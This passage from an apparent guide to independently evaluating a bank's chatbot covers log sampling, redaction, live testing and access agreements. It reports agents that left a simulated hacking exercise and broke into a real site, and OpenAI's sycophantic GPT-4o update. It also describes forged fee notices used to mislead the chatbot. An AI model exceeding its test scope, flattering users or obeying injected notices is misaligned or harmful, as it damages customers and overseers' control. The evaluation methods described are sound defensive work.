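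Facebook's data for misinformation researchers shows what can happen without an outside count. The company gave academics a large dataset on how people interacted with posts and links, and told them it covered all its US users. In September 2021 The New York Times reported that it covered only about half of them, the ones who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the fault by comparing the dataset with a report on popular content that Facebook had recently published. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Careful sampling within the dataset would not have helped the researchers, because people who avoided politics were not in it.

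### Estimating the rate in two stages

Failures are rare, so reviewers learn nothing new from most of the conversations in a random sample. A classifier that needs little compute can first screen every conversation and flag the suspicious ones. People then review a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the rest.

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the bank's million conversations in March as containing a misstated fee or rule, and reviewers find the following:

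| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 5,000 | 10 (0.2%) | 1,960 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 210 | 9,960 |

The estimated failure rate is 9,960 in a million, or about 1.0%, half the classifier's figure. The classifier raised about 12,000 false alarms and missed nearly 2,000 failures. Correcting only for the false alarms would have given 0.8%.

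To find the margin of error, let *W* be each group's share of all conversations, *p* its failure rate and *n* the number reviewed. The variance of the estimate is the sum, over the two groups, of

*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

The flagged group contributes 0.02² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500, or 0.000000192, to the variance. The other group contributes 0.98² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 5,000, or 0.000000383. The square root of the total is the standard error, 0.00076, or 0.076 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85% to 1.14%. The bank claimed a rate below 0.1%, so the claim is false by a wide margin.

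At two minutes each, reviewing 5,500 conversations takes about 183 hours. An equally precise simple random sample would need about 17,100 conversations, or 570 hours. The method also reduces how much private material leaves the bank, because the classifier can run on the bank's own machines and reviewers need only those 5,500 conversations.

A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate it, because the sample of unflagged conversations measures what the classifier missed. This matters when the classifier is itself a language model. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC warns of biased grading when the grader and the tested application use the same model or family of models, though PwC had not observed it in its own assessments. If the bank's chatbot misreads a line of the fee table, a classifier built on the same model might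 misread it too and miss the error. Reviewers would still find some of these errors in the unflagged sample.

The reviewers' own mistakes are harder to correct. If they wrongly mark one good conversation in 1,000 as a failure, about five of the ten failures in the unflagged group are false, and each adds 196 to the estimated total. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure found in that group and some of the conversations that passed. The unflagged group also accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so any extra reviewing time is better spent there. Even if reviewers had found no failures in that group, the classifier could plausibly have missed up to about 590, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases reviewed to get an upper limit on the failure rate.

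### New York City's hiring audits

New York City law gives preference to real records in bias audits of hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers there may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In the Singapore pilot, Fairly AI calculated impact ratios for a candidate-screening tool by sex, by race and by both combined.

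The city's rules call for historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it has given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data only when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained it. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

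That order of preference makes sense for a claim about how a tool treats real applicants, but the pooled records are its weak point. An employer whose tool has rejected only a few hundred people can publish ratios based mostly on other companies' applicants, who may apply for different jobs and face a different pass mark. A bank that bought its chatbot from a supplier would have the same problem with a failure rate calculated across all of the supplier's customers.

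Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tool, so a missing report may mean that an employer broke the law or that it decided the law did not apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. These findings cover publication and enforcement, not whether audits based on historical data are more accurate than audits based on test data.

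### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, but left out business, education and API customers. The sample therefore could not be used to study how companies use the model.

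In October 2025 OpenAI proposed searching the 20 million conversations itself and handing over only those that involved the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that conversations without any copied text were also relevant because they bear on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. An evaluator has a statistical reason to want the full sample too, since they can't calculate a failure rate from 300 bad conversations without knowing how many good ones there were. Stein accepted that users had a real privacy interest but considered it adequately protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material.

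The removal of details then caused its own dispute, which the publishers described in a July 2026 filing that asked the court to penalise OpenAI. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the file that arrived in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool that OpenAI had modified. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before fact-finding ended. The publishers say that this version still masked some of their names and web domains, which they needed to search for.

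They also allege that the sample was no longer random. OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up material online. They add that OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. OpenAI denies violating an order to preserve logs or misrepresenting its ability to search them, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes it as calling the sanctions request an "end run around proving their case". The request still appears to be pending. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York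 Times* that the court had not ruled on the main copyright questions by 2 November 2026 either.

The replacements weaken the sample regardless of who is right about OpenAI's motives. Users delete some kinds of conversation more readily than others, and processing errors may also affect some kinds more. An evaluator with the original list of identifiers could have compared the replaced conversations with the rest by date, length and use of web search.

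In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs can show how well the model and filter work together, but they don't reliably show what the model would have written without the filter.

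### De-identification and its alternatives

Replacing names with numbers does not make a conversation anonymous. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name, and New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chats hold more than search queries. OpenAI told a court that its logs often ran to over 5,000 words and might contain addresses or passwords, according to The Decoder. Neighbours could recognise a customer who tells a bank's chatbot about a divorce, a closed shop and a missed mortgage payment, even with every name removed.

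Heavier redaction protects people better but removes more evidence, and how much it removes depends on the claim being tested. To check a fee, reviewers need the amount, the date and the account type, but not the customer's name. The bank can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Customer A" or "Shop 2", instead of blanking it, so that reviewers can still follow who paid whom. If the claim is that the chatbot treats customers with foreign names as well as others, reviewers cannot test it without the names.

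The evaluator can measure how many failures redaction hides. Suppose reviewers read 300 flagged conversations in their original form at the bank and find 120 failures, while other reviewers read the redacted versions and find 90. Redaction has hidden a quarter of the failures. The bank can then change the redaction rules, or the evaluator can adjust the estimate to account for the loss. Redacting with software is quick. In August 2025 OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco estimated that processing 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. People have to check the result, and a hurried bank is likely to skip that step.

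Reading on site avoids much of the problem. Reviewers see the original conversations on the bank's premises and leave with only their labels and notes. Two reviewers would need two to three weeks to read the bank's 5,500 conversations. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in 2024 to let the publishers inspect its training data in a controlled room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said that OpenAI refused to install some software and that its engineers erased their search results. OpenAI answers in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a change the Times itself had requested wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, that no data was lost, and that the Times needed only to run its searches again. The bank and its evaluator can avoid an argument like this by testing the software before the reviewers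 arrive and saving the reviewers' work in two places.

The bank can also run the evaluator's queries and return only counts, which reveals the least about customers. For example, the evaluator might ask how many conversations mention cash withdrawals abroad and how many of those contain the figure 1%. The evaluator must then trust the bank to run the queries correctly and to describe accurately what it can search. In May 2025 Monaco told the court that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 showed that the company had already built such tools, an accusation that OpenAI also denies.

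Planted conversations help here as well. If the evaluator has held 59 chats about withdrawals abroad and the bank's query finds only 40 of them, either the query or the log is faulty. The evaluator can also sit beside the engineer who runs the query and pick 20 of the matching conversations to read on the screen. Counts work for exact phrases, but a failure such as an omitted exception is hard to describe in a query, so someone has to read the conversations to find it.

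## Testing the live production system

On the live chatbot, the evaluator can choose the questions and get the answers a customer would get. Logs contain only the questions customers happened to ask, and a staging copy may answer differently from the live system. But live tests can block real cards and slow the service for other users, so the evaluator should use them only for claims that cannot be checked with the logs or the staging copy.

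### Claims that need production

Some of the bank's safeguards sit outside the chatbot. The bank may cap the number of messages per hour, lock an account after repeated attacks, or pass an upset customer to a member of staff. A copy reached through an API may have none of these safeguards, and logs only show how they worked when a customer triggered them. To test them as customers experience them, someone has to trigger them in the app.

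*Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports on a workshop where Ilona Cohen of the vulnerability-reporting company HackerOne argued that attack tests work better the more closely they resemble real use. This gives the bank a reason to check whether the attacks that worked on the copy also work in production.

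Claims about behaviour under load also have to be tested on the live service. Customers already create heavy traffic, so the evaluator can send a few questions at the busiest hour and they will pass through the same crowded servers. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, an evaluator who started 18 separate conversations would have had a 95% chance of getting at least one that was misrouted. In the fault's first weeks, the same chance would have required 373 conversations.

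Claims about personalisation also require live testing, because invented customers lack years of payments, complaints and closed accounts. Results from the staging copy apply to the live chatbot only if the two behave the same way, and comparing their answers statistically takes about 250 live messages.

### From customer accounts to production logins

The least intrusive way to test is to chat from ordinary customer accounts. Banks check the identity of anyone who opens an account, so the evaluator cannot invent customers and needs volunteers who are already customers of the bank. The volunteers send prepared questions and save the answers. If the bank does not know who they are, it cannot treat them specially. The evaluator gets only a few answers and no traces, and the accounts hold real money.

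The bank can create test accounts on the live service and mark them in its systems. It can then raise their message limits, leave them out of its usage figures and undo their transactions. But the software can also treat marked accounts differently in other ways, by design or by accident. For example, an account that skips the message cap might also skip an abuse check that depends on it. The evaluator can look for such differences by sending some of the same questions from unmarked accounts.

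Shadow testing sends a copy of live requests to a second instance, and the evaluator compares its answers with the live ones. Users see only the live answers. If the second instance is the staging copy, the evaluator learns whether it handles real customers' questions as the live chatbot does. The second instance's tools must be simulated, because otherwise a customer who reports one stolen card could trigger two requests to block it. As with replayed logs, the comparison is fair for only one reply at a time. Copying 5% of the bank's eight million monthly model calls would add 400,000 calls to the bill.

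The bank can also run an A/B test, giving a new version to a small share of customers and comparing their conversations with everyone else's. These customers see the new version's answers and may act on them. If the old version misstated a fee in one conversation in 1,000 and the new one in two, detecting the difference would again take about 23,500 conversations with each version. A 1% share of customers would have that many conversations with the new version in a little over two months, and about 47 of them would contain a wrong fee. A 5% share would take about two weeks, with the same number of wrong answers.

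Credentials inside the service are the most intrusive form of production access. A login to the bank's production monitoring would show the current filter settings and the traces of live conversations, but it could also show every customer's messages. The evaluator gets most of the benefit from a read-only login that covers only the evaluator's own conversations and expires on the last day of testing.

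### Hazards and controls

| Hazard | How it could happen at the bank | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Real transactions | The chatbot blocks a card that a volunteer needs | Use a spare card and a small balance, and agree beforehand how to reverse each action |
| Distorted usage figures | Test chats swell the count for one topic | Give the bank a list of the test chats afterwards |
| Overload | Test messages use up the model supplier's request limit | Cap the rate of messages, and stop if customers' waiting times rise |
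| Exposure of customers' data | A production login shows other people's chats | Restrict the login, and stop if the chatbot reveals anyone else's details |
| Account bans | Abuse detection at the bank or its supplier mistakes the test for an attack | Warn the supplier, and search for attacks on the copy |
| Effects on people who did not consent | Customers in an A/B test get a wrong fee | Keep the group small, check its answers daily, and refund anyone misled |

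Test chats distort the bank's figures more when those figures cover fewer conversations. Three hundred test chats add little to a total of a million. But if customers hold only 2,000 chats a month about cash withdrawals abroad, and all the tests are on that topic, they raise its count by 15%.

A ban by the supplier could do the most damage. The supplier receives every message under the bank's account, so if the evaluator's forged fee notices trigger its abuse detection, it could suspend the bank, and the chatbot would stop working for all the bank's customers.

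GitLab ran into several of these hazards. Its chat evaluation ran once a day on gitlab.com, the service its customers use, according to GitLab's *How do I know if my Duo Chat prompt change makes Chat better?*. The evaluations could cause an outage or use up GitLab's allowance from outside model providers. Developers needed approval from the security and infrastructure teams to exempt a test account from the request limits, which delayed work whenever they needed a new account. In the planning note, GitLab listed three projects that the arrangement was slowing, including evaluations of a feature that explains security vulnerabilities.

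GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* now describe a tool that goes further than the planned move to staging by starting a new instance for a run, testing it and reporting the scores to the developer. This lets developers check whether a changed prompt works better before they release it. GitLab did not give less accurate live results as a reason for moving, and a new instance with no other users cannot show how a feature behaves under load. An outside evaluator who needs a few hundred live messages would cause much less disruption than GitLab's growing number of automated evaluations.

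### OpenAI's sycophancy update

Live evidence can also mislead. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

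OpenAI's evaluations on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The update had also added thumbs ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The live test therefore partly measured the same agreeableness that the training had increased. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed this bias.

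A bank customer who reads that cash withdrawals abroad cost 1% will probably like that answer better than the correct 3%. If the bank judges an A/B test by customer ratings, the version that understates fees may win. Reviewers should grade both versions' answers against the fee table.

OpenAI also found that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial alone, and that some may have caused the problem only in combination. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Both findings support testing the whole system from accounts with a chat history.

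After two days of monitoring the release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April as a quick remedy and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An A/B test needs a stop rule that allows for such a delay. The bank has about 33,000 conversations a day, so a one-day delay would expose about 330 conversations to the new version if 1% of customers had it, and all 33,000 if every customer did.

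### Attack tests on live banks

A bank may already be legally required to allow outside tests of its live systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022) requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which skilled testers imitate real attackers. The tests must run on live production systems that support critical or important functions. Firms must undergo them at least every three years, though their supervisor can change the frequency.

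The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They cover systemically important banks and large payment firms, among others, unless the authority decides that testing a particular firm isn't justified. The rules follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework the European Central Bank first published in 2018.

A small *control team* within the firm manages the test. The *blue team*, the staff who defend the firm's systems, does not know about it. If they knew, they would probably be more alert, which would change the result. This is a human counterpart to evaluation awareness. Only people who need to know about the test are told, and they refer to it by a code name where possible. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) warns that a bank can lose its certificate of completion over a breach of secrecy.

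Before testing, the control team assesses risks such as interrupted services, corrupted data and systems left only partly restored. Testers carry out at least three attack scenarios over at least 12 weeks and report every week. They may not deliberately interrupt critical functions, alter data in an uncontrolled way or touch systems outside the agreed scope. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the later stages of the attack.

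In exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damage or disruption, the head of the control team may suspend the test. For the large banks it supervises, the European Central Bank says the control team can order a pause at any time if it is concerned about damage and the authority's test manager agrees. After the test, the testers remove any malware they installed, securely delete stolen passwords, and replay the attack with the defenders.

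The whole exercise can last a year. A firm has up to six months to define the scope, research into likely attackers takes about four weeks, testing takes at least 12 weeks, and the firm has up to ten weeks after the attacks to finish the replay.

The precedent shows that supervisors consider live testing safe enough for payment systems when somebody inside the firm can stop it. But these tests do not measure how often a system gives wrong answers, and they would include the bank's chatbot only if it supported a critical or important function. For a test of a few hundred questions about fees, two people at the bank who know about the test can do the control team's job.

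### The EU AI Act's rules for real-world tests

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before launch. It covers tests by a provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. It would apply if the bank tried out a new credit-scoring system on real loan applicants. It does not cover an outside evaluation of a fee chatbot that is already in use and probably not high-risk.

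The provider must submit a plan stating the test's aims, methods, location, duration and participants to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The provider must also register the test. Testing may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority.

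Participants must give informed consent. In the text Mishcon de Reya publishes, they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and the provider must tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, authorities can inspect a test without notice, and providers must report serious incidents to them. Under the adopted Act (European Union, 2024), an authority can then suspend the test, end it or demand changes.

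Under DORA, the firm's defenders aren't told about a test, while the AI Act requires consent from people affected by the system's decisions. Because these rules apply to different people, the bank's evaluator can respect both principles by getting the volunteers' consent and not telling the staff who run the chatbot which accounts belong to the volunteers.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated products. The extension has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one regulatory sandbox each, a supervised programme that can include real-world tests. The law also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2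 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The European Union also gave its AI Office the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. With some exceptions, this power covers systems built by the developer of the underlying model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It does not cover the bank's chatbot because the bank rents its model from another company.

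### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but the account's terms may forbid it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected public comments on the risks to outside testers, and its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) lists legal claims for breach of copyright or contract, and for getting around a site's terms or controls, for example by collecting data automatically. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* may have narrowed US computer-fraud law in this area, but it did not fully remove researchers' fears.

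Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The developers' terms did not allow researchers to try to bypass the safeguards of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Companies also suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws.

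The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and under published rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one in March 2024. Many companies already make this promise to people who look for flaws in ordinary software, and the US Department of Justice provides safeguards for them too. These protections do not extend easily to AI because they cover security testing but not explicitly tests for bias or harmful output, as Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the 2024 workshop. They may not explicitly cover a test of whether a chatbot misstates fees either.

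Companies reasonably worry that attackers could exploit a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. NTIA recommends vetting researchers and monitoring their access to sensitive components. That would be excessive for people who only ask a public chatbot questions. For them, a safe harbour could instead limit what they may do, for example by forbidding them to keep other users' data.

Early in 2025, companies mostly offered outside testers protection by invitation or for particular kinds of flaw. Some paid rewards for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research. OpenAI ran a network of invited outside testers and worked with government AI safety institutes. Cohen said that HackerOne's programmes had reduced the legal risk for participants. Terms change often, so an evaluator should read the current ones before testing. They should check whether the protection applies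 to research on wrong answers as well as security flaws, and whether it rules out account bans as well as lawsuits.

The bank's permission is not enough either, because the supplier has its own terms. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that it is unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many companies use. If the forged notice works because of a flaw in the rented model, both the bank and the supplier need to know. An evaluator without permission should only ask ordinary questions by hand, because a bank could treat forged notices as attempted fraud.

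### A small production check for the bank

Suppose the evaluator has finished testing on the copy and sampling the logs. A live check could then cover the filters, behaviour at busy times and the match between the copy and the live chatbot. With the bank's agreement and rules that both sides have settled beforehand, it could run like this:

1. Ten customers volunteer, all using the same language. The evaluator explains the test in writing, lets them withdraw at any time and gets the bank's promise to reverse anything the chatbot does to their accounts.
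2. Two people at the bank, one from operations and one from security, know the dates but not the volunteers' names. They warn the model supplier.
3. In the busiest hour of a weekday, each volunteer asks the same 25 questions by hand, each in a new conversation. This produces 250 answers and stays under the limit of 30 messages an hour.
4. The volunteers repeat the questions at a quiet hour. The evaluator also puts them to the copy, from ten logins with matching account types.
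5. On another day, each volunteer sends one harmless message that the input filter should always block.
6. One volunteer reports a spare card stolen, then checks that the chatbot has blocked that card and no other.
7. Last of all, five volunteers each paste in a forged fee notice that fooled the copy in half of its attempts.

The evaluator compares the busy-hour answers with the quiet-hour ones before comparing either set with the copy's. If the live answers differ by time of day, load is a likely cause. If they agree with each other but not with the copy's, the evaluator should find out why before relying on the copy's results. If the forged notice fooled the live chatbot half the time, as it did the copy, the chance of all five attempts failing would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five failures would suggest that the live service has some protection that the copy lacks, but that protection might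 not stop a different notice.

The evaluator stops the test if the chatbot reveals someone else's details, changes anything a volunteer did not ask it to change, or slows down noticeably for other customers. The bank's two contacts can also stop it with a phone call. People type every message, so the test ends within minutes of a decision to stop.

The check uses 516 messages, and grading the 500 answers about fees takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. A fault that affected 1.2% of busy-hour answers would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 250 busy-hour answers. But even if all 500 answers were correct, the failure rate on fee questions could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the limit in the bank's claim, so the log sample remains the evidence for that claim.

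Once the volunteers have finished, the evaluator looks for their conversations in the bank's log. If all 500 conversations about fees are there, the log is probably missing fewer than 0.6% of such conversations. The evaluator gives the bank the list of test chats only after this search, so that the bank can remove them from its usage figures, replace the blocked card and check the filter's log entries for the ten harmless messages.

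## Agreeing the access in advance

The live check depends on promises made beforehand, such as the bank's promise to reverse a blocked card, and these belong in the access schedule. An evaluator who negotiates access after testing has begun is in a weak position, because by then the bank may know which answers look bad.

### Who has to agree, and in what order

At the bank, the managers responsible for the chatbot usually start the conversation with the evaluator. The model supplier, the privacy officer and the security officer can each block the evaluation later, so it is best to involve them early:

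1. The bank and the evaluator sign a short confidentiality agreement. The bank then describes the system, and the two agree the claim, the failure and the threshold. The evaluator lists the access that the claim requires.
2. The bank asks the supplier whether the dated model version will stay available until testing ends, whether the supplier's terms allow attack tests from the bank's account, and whether it will provide daily counts of the bank's calls.
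3. The privacy officer decides which log fields the evaluator may see, and whether reviewers will read conversations at the bank or receive redacted copies. The bank suspends routine deletion of the logs.
4. The security officer checks the evaluator's own security and approves each login.
5. Somebody senior to the chatbot's managers signs the schedule. If the report is for the board, this could be the head of internal audit.
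6. The two sides try out every kind of access before the testing period starts.

The parties consult the supplier early because the bank does not control the model version and so cannot promise to pin it. A letter from the supplier answering the three questions is enough, and is quicker to get than its signature on the main contract. If the supplier refuses to allow attack tests, the evaluator cannot send forged notices to the staging copy either, because the copy calls the same supplier's model. The parties should then drop attacks from the scope before anybody pays to test them.

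The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build the most capable AI models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices under which assessors have to show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also recommends a mandatory security assessment of the evaluator. One of its examples is the theft of access tokens used by Drift, an AI chatbot from Salesloft that other firms had connected to their customer databases. Google reported in August 2025 that attackers had used the stolen tokens to copy large volumes of customer data. An evaluator's login could give attackers a similar way into the bank.

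### The schedule for the bank's chatbot

The entries below are invented.

| Clause | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The claim that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 misstates a fee or a rule, and whether forged notices can cause such an answer. Covers the chatbot in the app, with its prompt, retrieval, filters and tools. |
| Environment | The staging copy through an API, the logs for March, and ten volunteers' accounts on the live service for three days. |
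| Version pin and notice of changes | A dated model release, prompt version 41, the current fee table and both filters on. Two business days' notice of any change, or notice within 24 hours after an emergency fix. |
| Depth | The system prompt, retrieved passages, tool calls, and answers before and after filtering. The evaluator can switch filters off on the copy. |
| Rate limits | 5,000 requests every eight hours on the copy, and the ordinary 30 messages an hour on each volunteer's account. |
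| Log fields and period | Every conversation that a customer began in the app from 1 to 31 March, with the fields listed by name. Identifiers and start times come first. |
| Time | 20 business days from the day every kind of access works, plus a day for each day lost to a fault at the bank. |
| Staff support | A named engineer who replies within four working hours, and 20 hours of a fee specialist's time. |
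| Data handling and deletion | Reviewers read the sample at the bank and take away only labels and notes. Logins expire on the last day. The bank seals the sample for two years and then deletes it. |
| Stop rules | Either side can stop the live test by phone. Each tells the other about any incident within 24 hours. Testing resumes when both agree. |
| Publication and review | The bank has ten business days to point out factual errors and confidential details. The evaluator decides what to change, apart from confidential details, and the bank can add a reply. |
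| Withheld access | The evaluator records the request and the bank's reason. The head of internal audit rules within two business days. The report lists any refusal that stands. |

An unclear scope can let a test reach systems it should not touch. OpenAI (2026) reported two cases in August. The UK's AI Security Institute had given AI agents internet access during a hacking exercise on simulated networks so that they could download tools, but had not told them how they were allowed to use it. Some agents used real accounts and services outside the simulation. In the other case, the testing firm Irregular had meant to cut its exercise off from the internet, but a faulty configuration left it connected. The name of an invented target matched a real web domain, and a model broke into the real site. The bank's forged notices will also name invented companies, so the scope should require them to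 use web addresses that nobody can register. It should also list the systems that the chatbot can reach but the tests must not touch.

The environment entry should name each instance and allow the evaluator to publish which instance produced each result. Readers of the report can then tell where each result came from, which several of the Singapore case studies leave unclear.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the model, its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and "harness", the software that lets a model carry out a task. The bank could start the version pin from this list and add its prompt and fee table. The schedule allows emergency changes so that the pin does not stop the bank from fixing a fault that is costing customers money. If the bank tells the evaluator promptly about such a change, the evaluator can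 report results from before and after it separately.

If the agreement has no entry for depth, the evaluator might find the first wrong fee and only then learn that nobody had agreed to show the retrieved passages. The bank's software might also not record those passages, so the trial run should include opening a complete trace.

Rate limits affect results because they restrict how much testing the evaluator can do. OpenAI reports that when the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyberattack evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. If a forged notice works on the bank's chatbot once in 500 attempts and the evaluator can make only 100, there is an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) that none will succeed.

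The log entry has to take effect long before testing starts. Suppose the bank deletes conversations after 90 days and negotiations last until 10 June. By then, the bank would have deleted everything up to 12 March, including nearly 400,000 of March's million conversations. It can prevent this by suspending deletion on the day of the first request. If a customer asks the bank to delete a conversation, it can delete the text but keep the identifier and start time, so that the evaluator can count the deleted conversations.

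The testing period should start when the access works, not when the parties sign. Reading 5,500 logged conversations and grading 500 live answers takes about 200 hours, or 12 to 13 working days for two reviewers. If connecting the evaluator's software took the first week of a 20-day period, the reviewers would have only two or three days left for other work. Staff support also matters, because a fault that the bank takes two days to repair would use up a tenth of the period. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company have a dedicated liaison to coordinate the evaluation, a practice used in other industries.

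Data handling is usually about protecting the deployer's information, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too. Without it, others may find it hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results. OpenAI has given some evaluators "zero data retention" where they needed it, so it does not store their queries. The bank cannot easily do the same, because the evaluator wants the copy's logs for comparison. Instead, the bank can limit who reads the logs and promise not to use the test questions to correct any answer before the last day.

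If everybody destroyed the sample when the report came out, nobody could check a disputed finding. Under the schedule, the bank therefore keeps the sealed conversations and the evaluator keeps the identifiers and labels, so neither can change the evidence alone.

The stop rules include a deadline for reporting incidents because people tend to wait until they understand what happened. The AI Security Institute detected its agents' activity on 28 July 2026 and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. The bank's supplier should also hear quickly if a test message has triggered its abuse detection.

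Publication rights determine whether anyone outside the bank learns of a bad result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may publish non-commercial research if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI first approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. OpenAI says that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and reports by the evaluation organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have passed this review. But the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and don't let evaluators appeal. Under the bank's schedule, the evaluator decides disputes about accuracy, because anyone with the right to approve the wording could also block the finding.

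One of OpenAI's excerpts exempts publications based on the public version of its technology. The bank should likewise not need to approve findings from its customer app, because any customer could have seen the same answers.

The last clause covers access that the bank promises and then withholds. The parties can agree in advance which conclusion each item supports. For example, the evaluator gives no verdict on the failure rate without the March logs, and applies results from the copy only to the copy without the live accounts. The evaluator's fee should be due in full whether or not the bank provides the access, so that the evaluator has no financial reason to accept less and keep quiet about it.

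### What counts as enough access

Several organisations have published terms that the bank and the evaluator could borrow. Most wrote them for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and for questions such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

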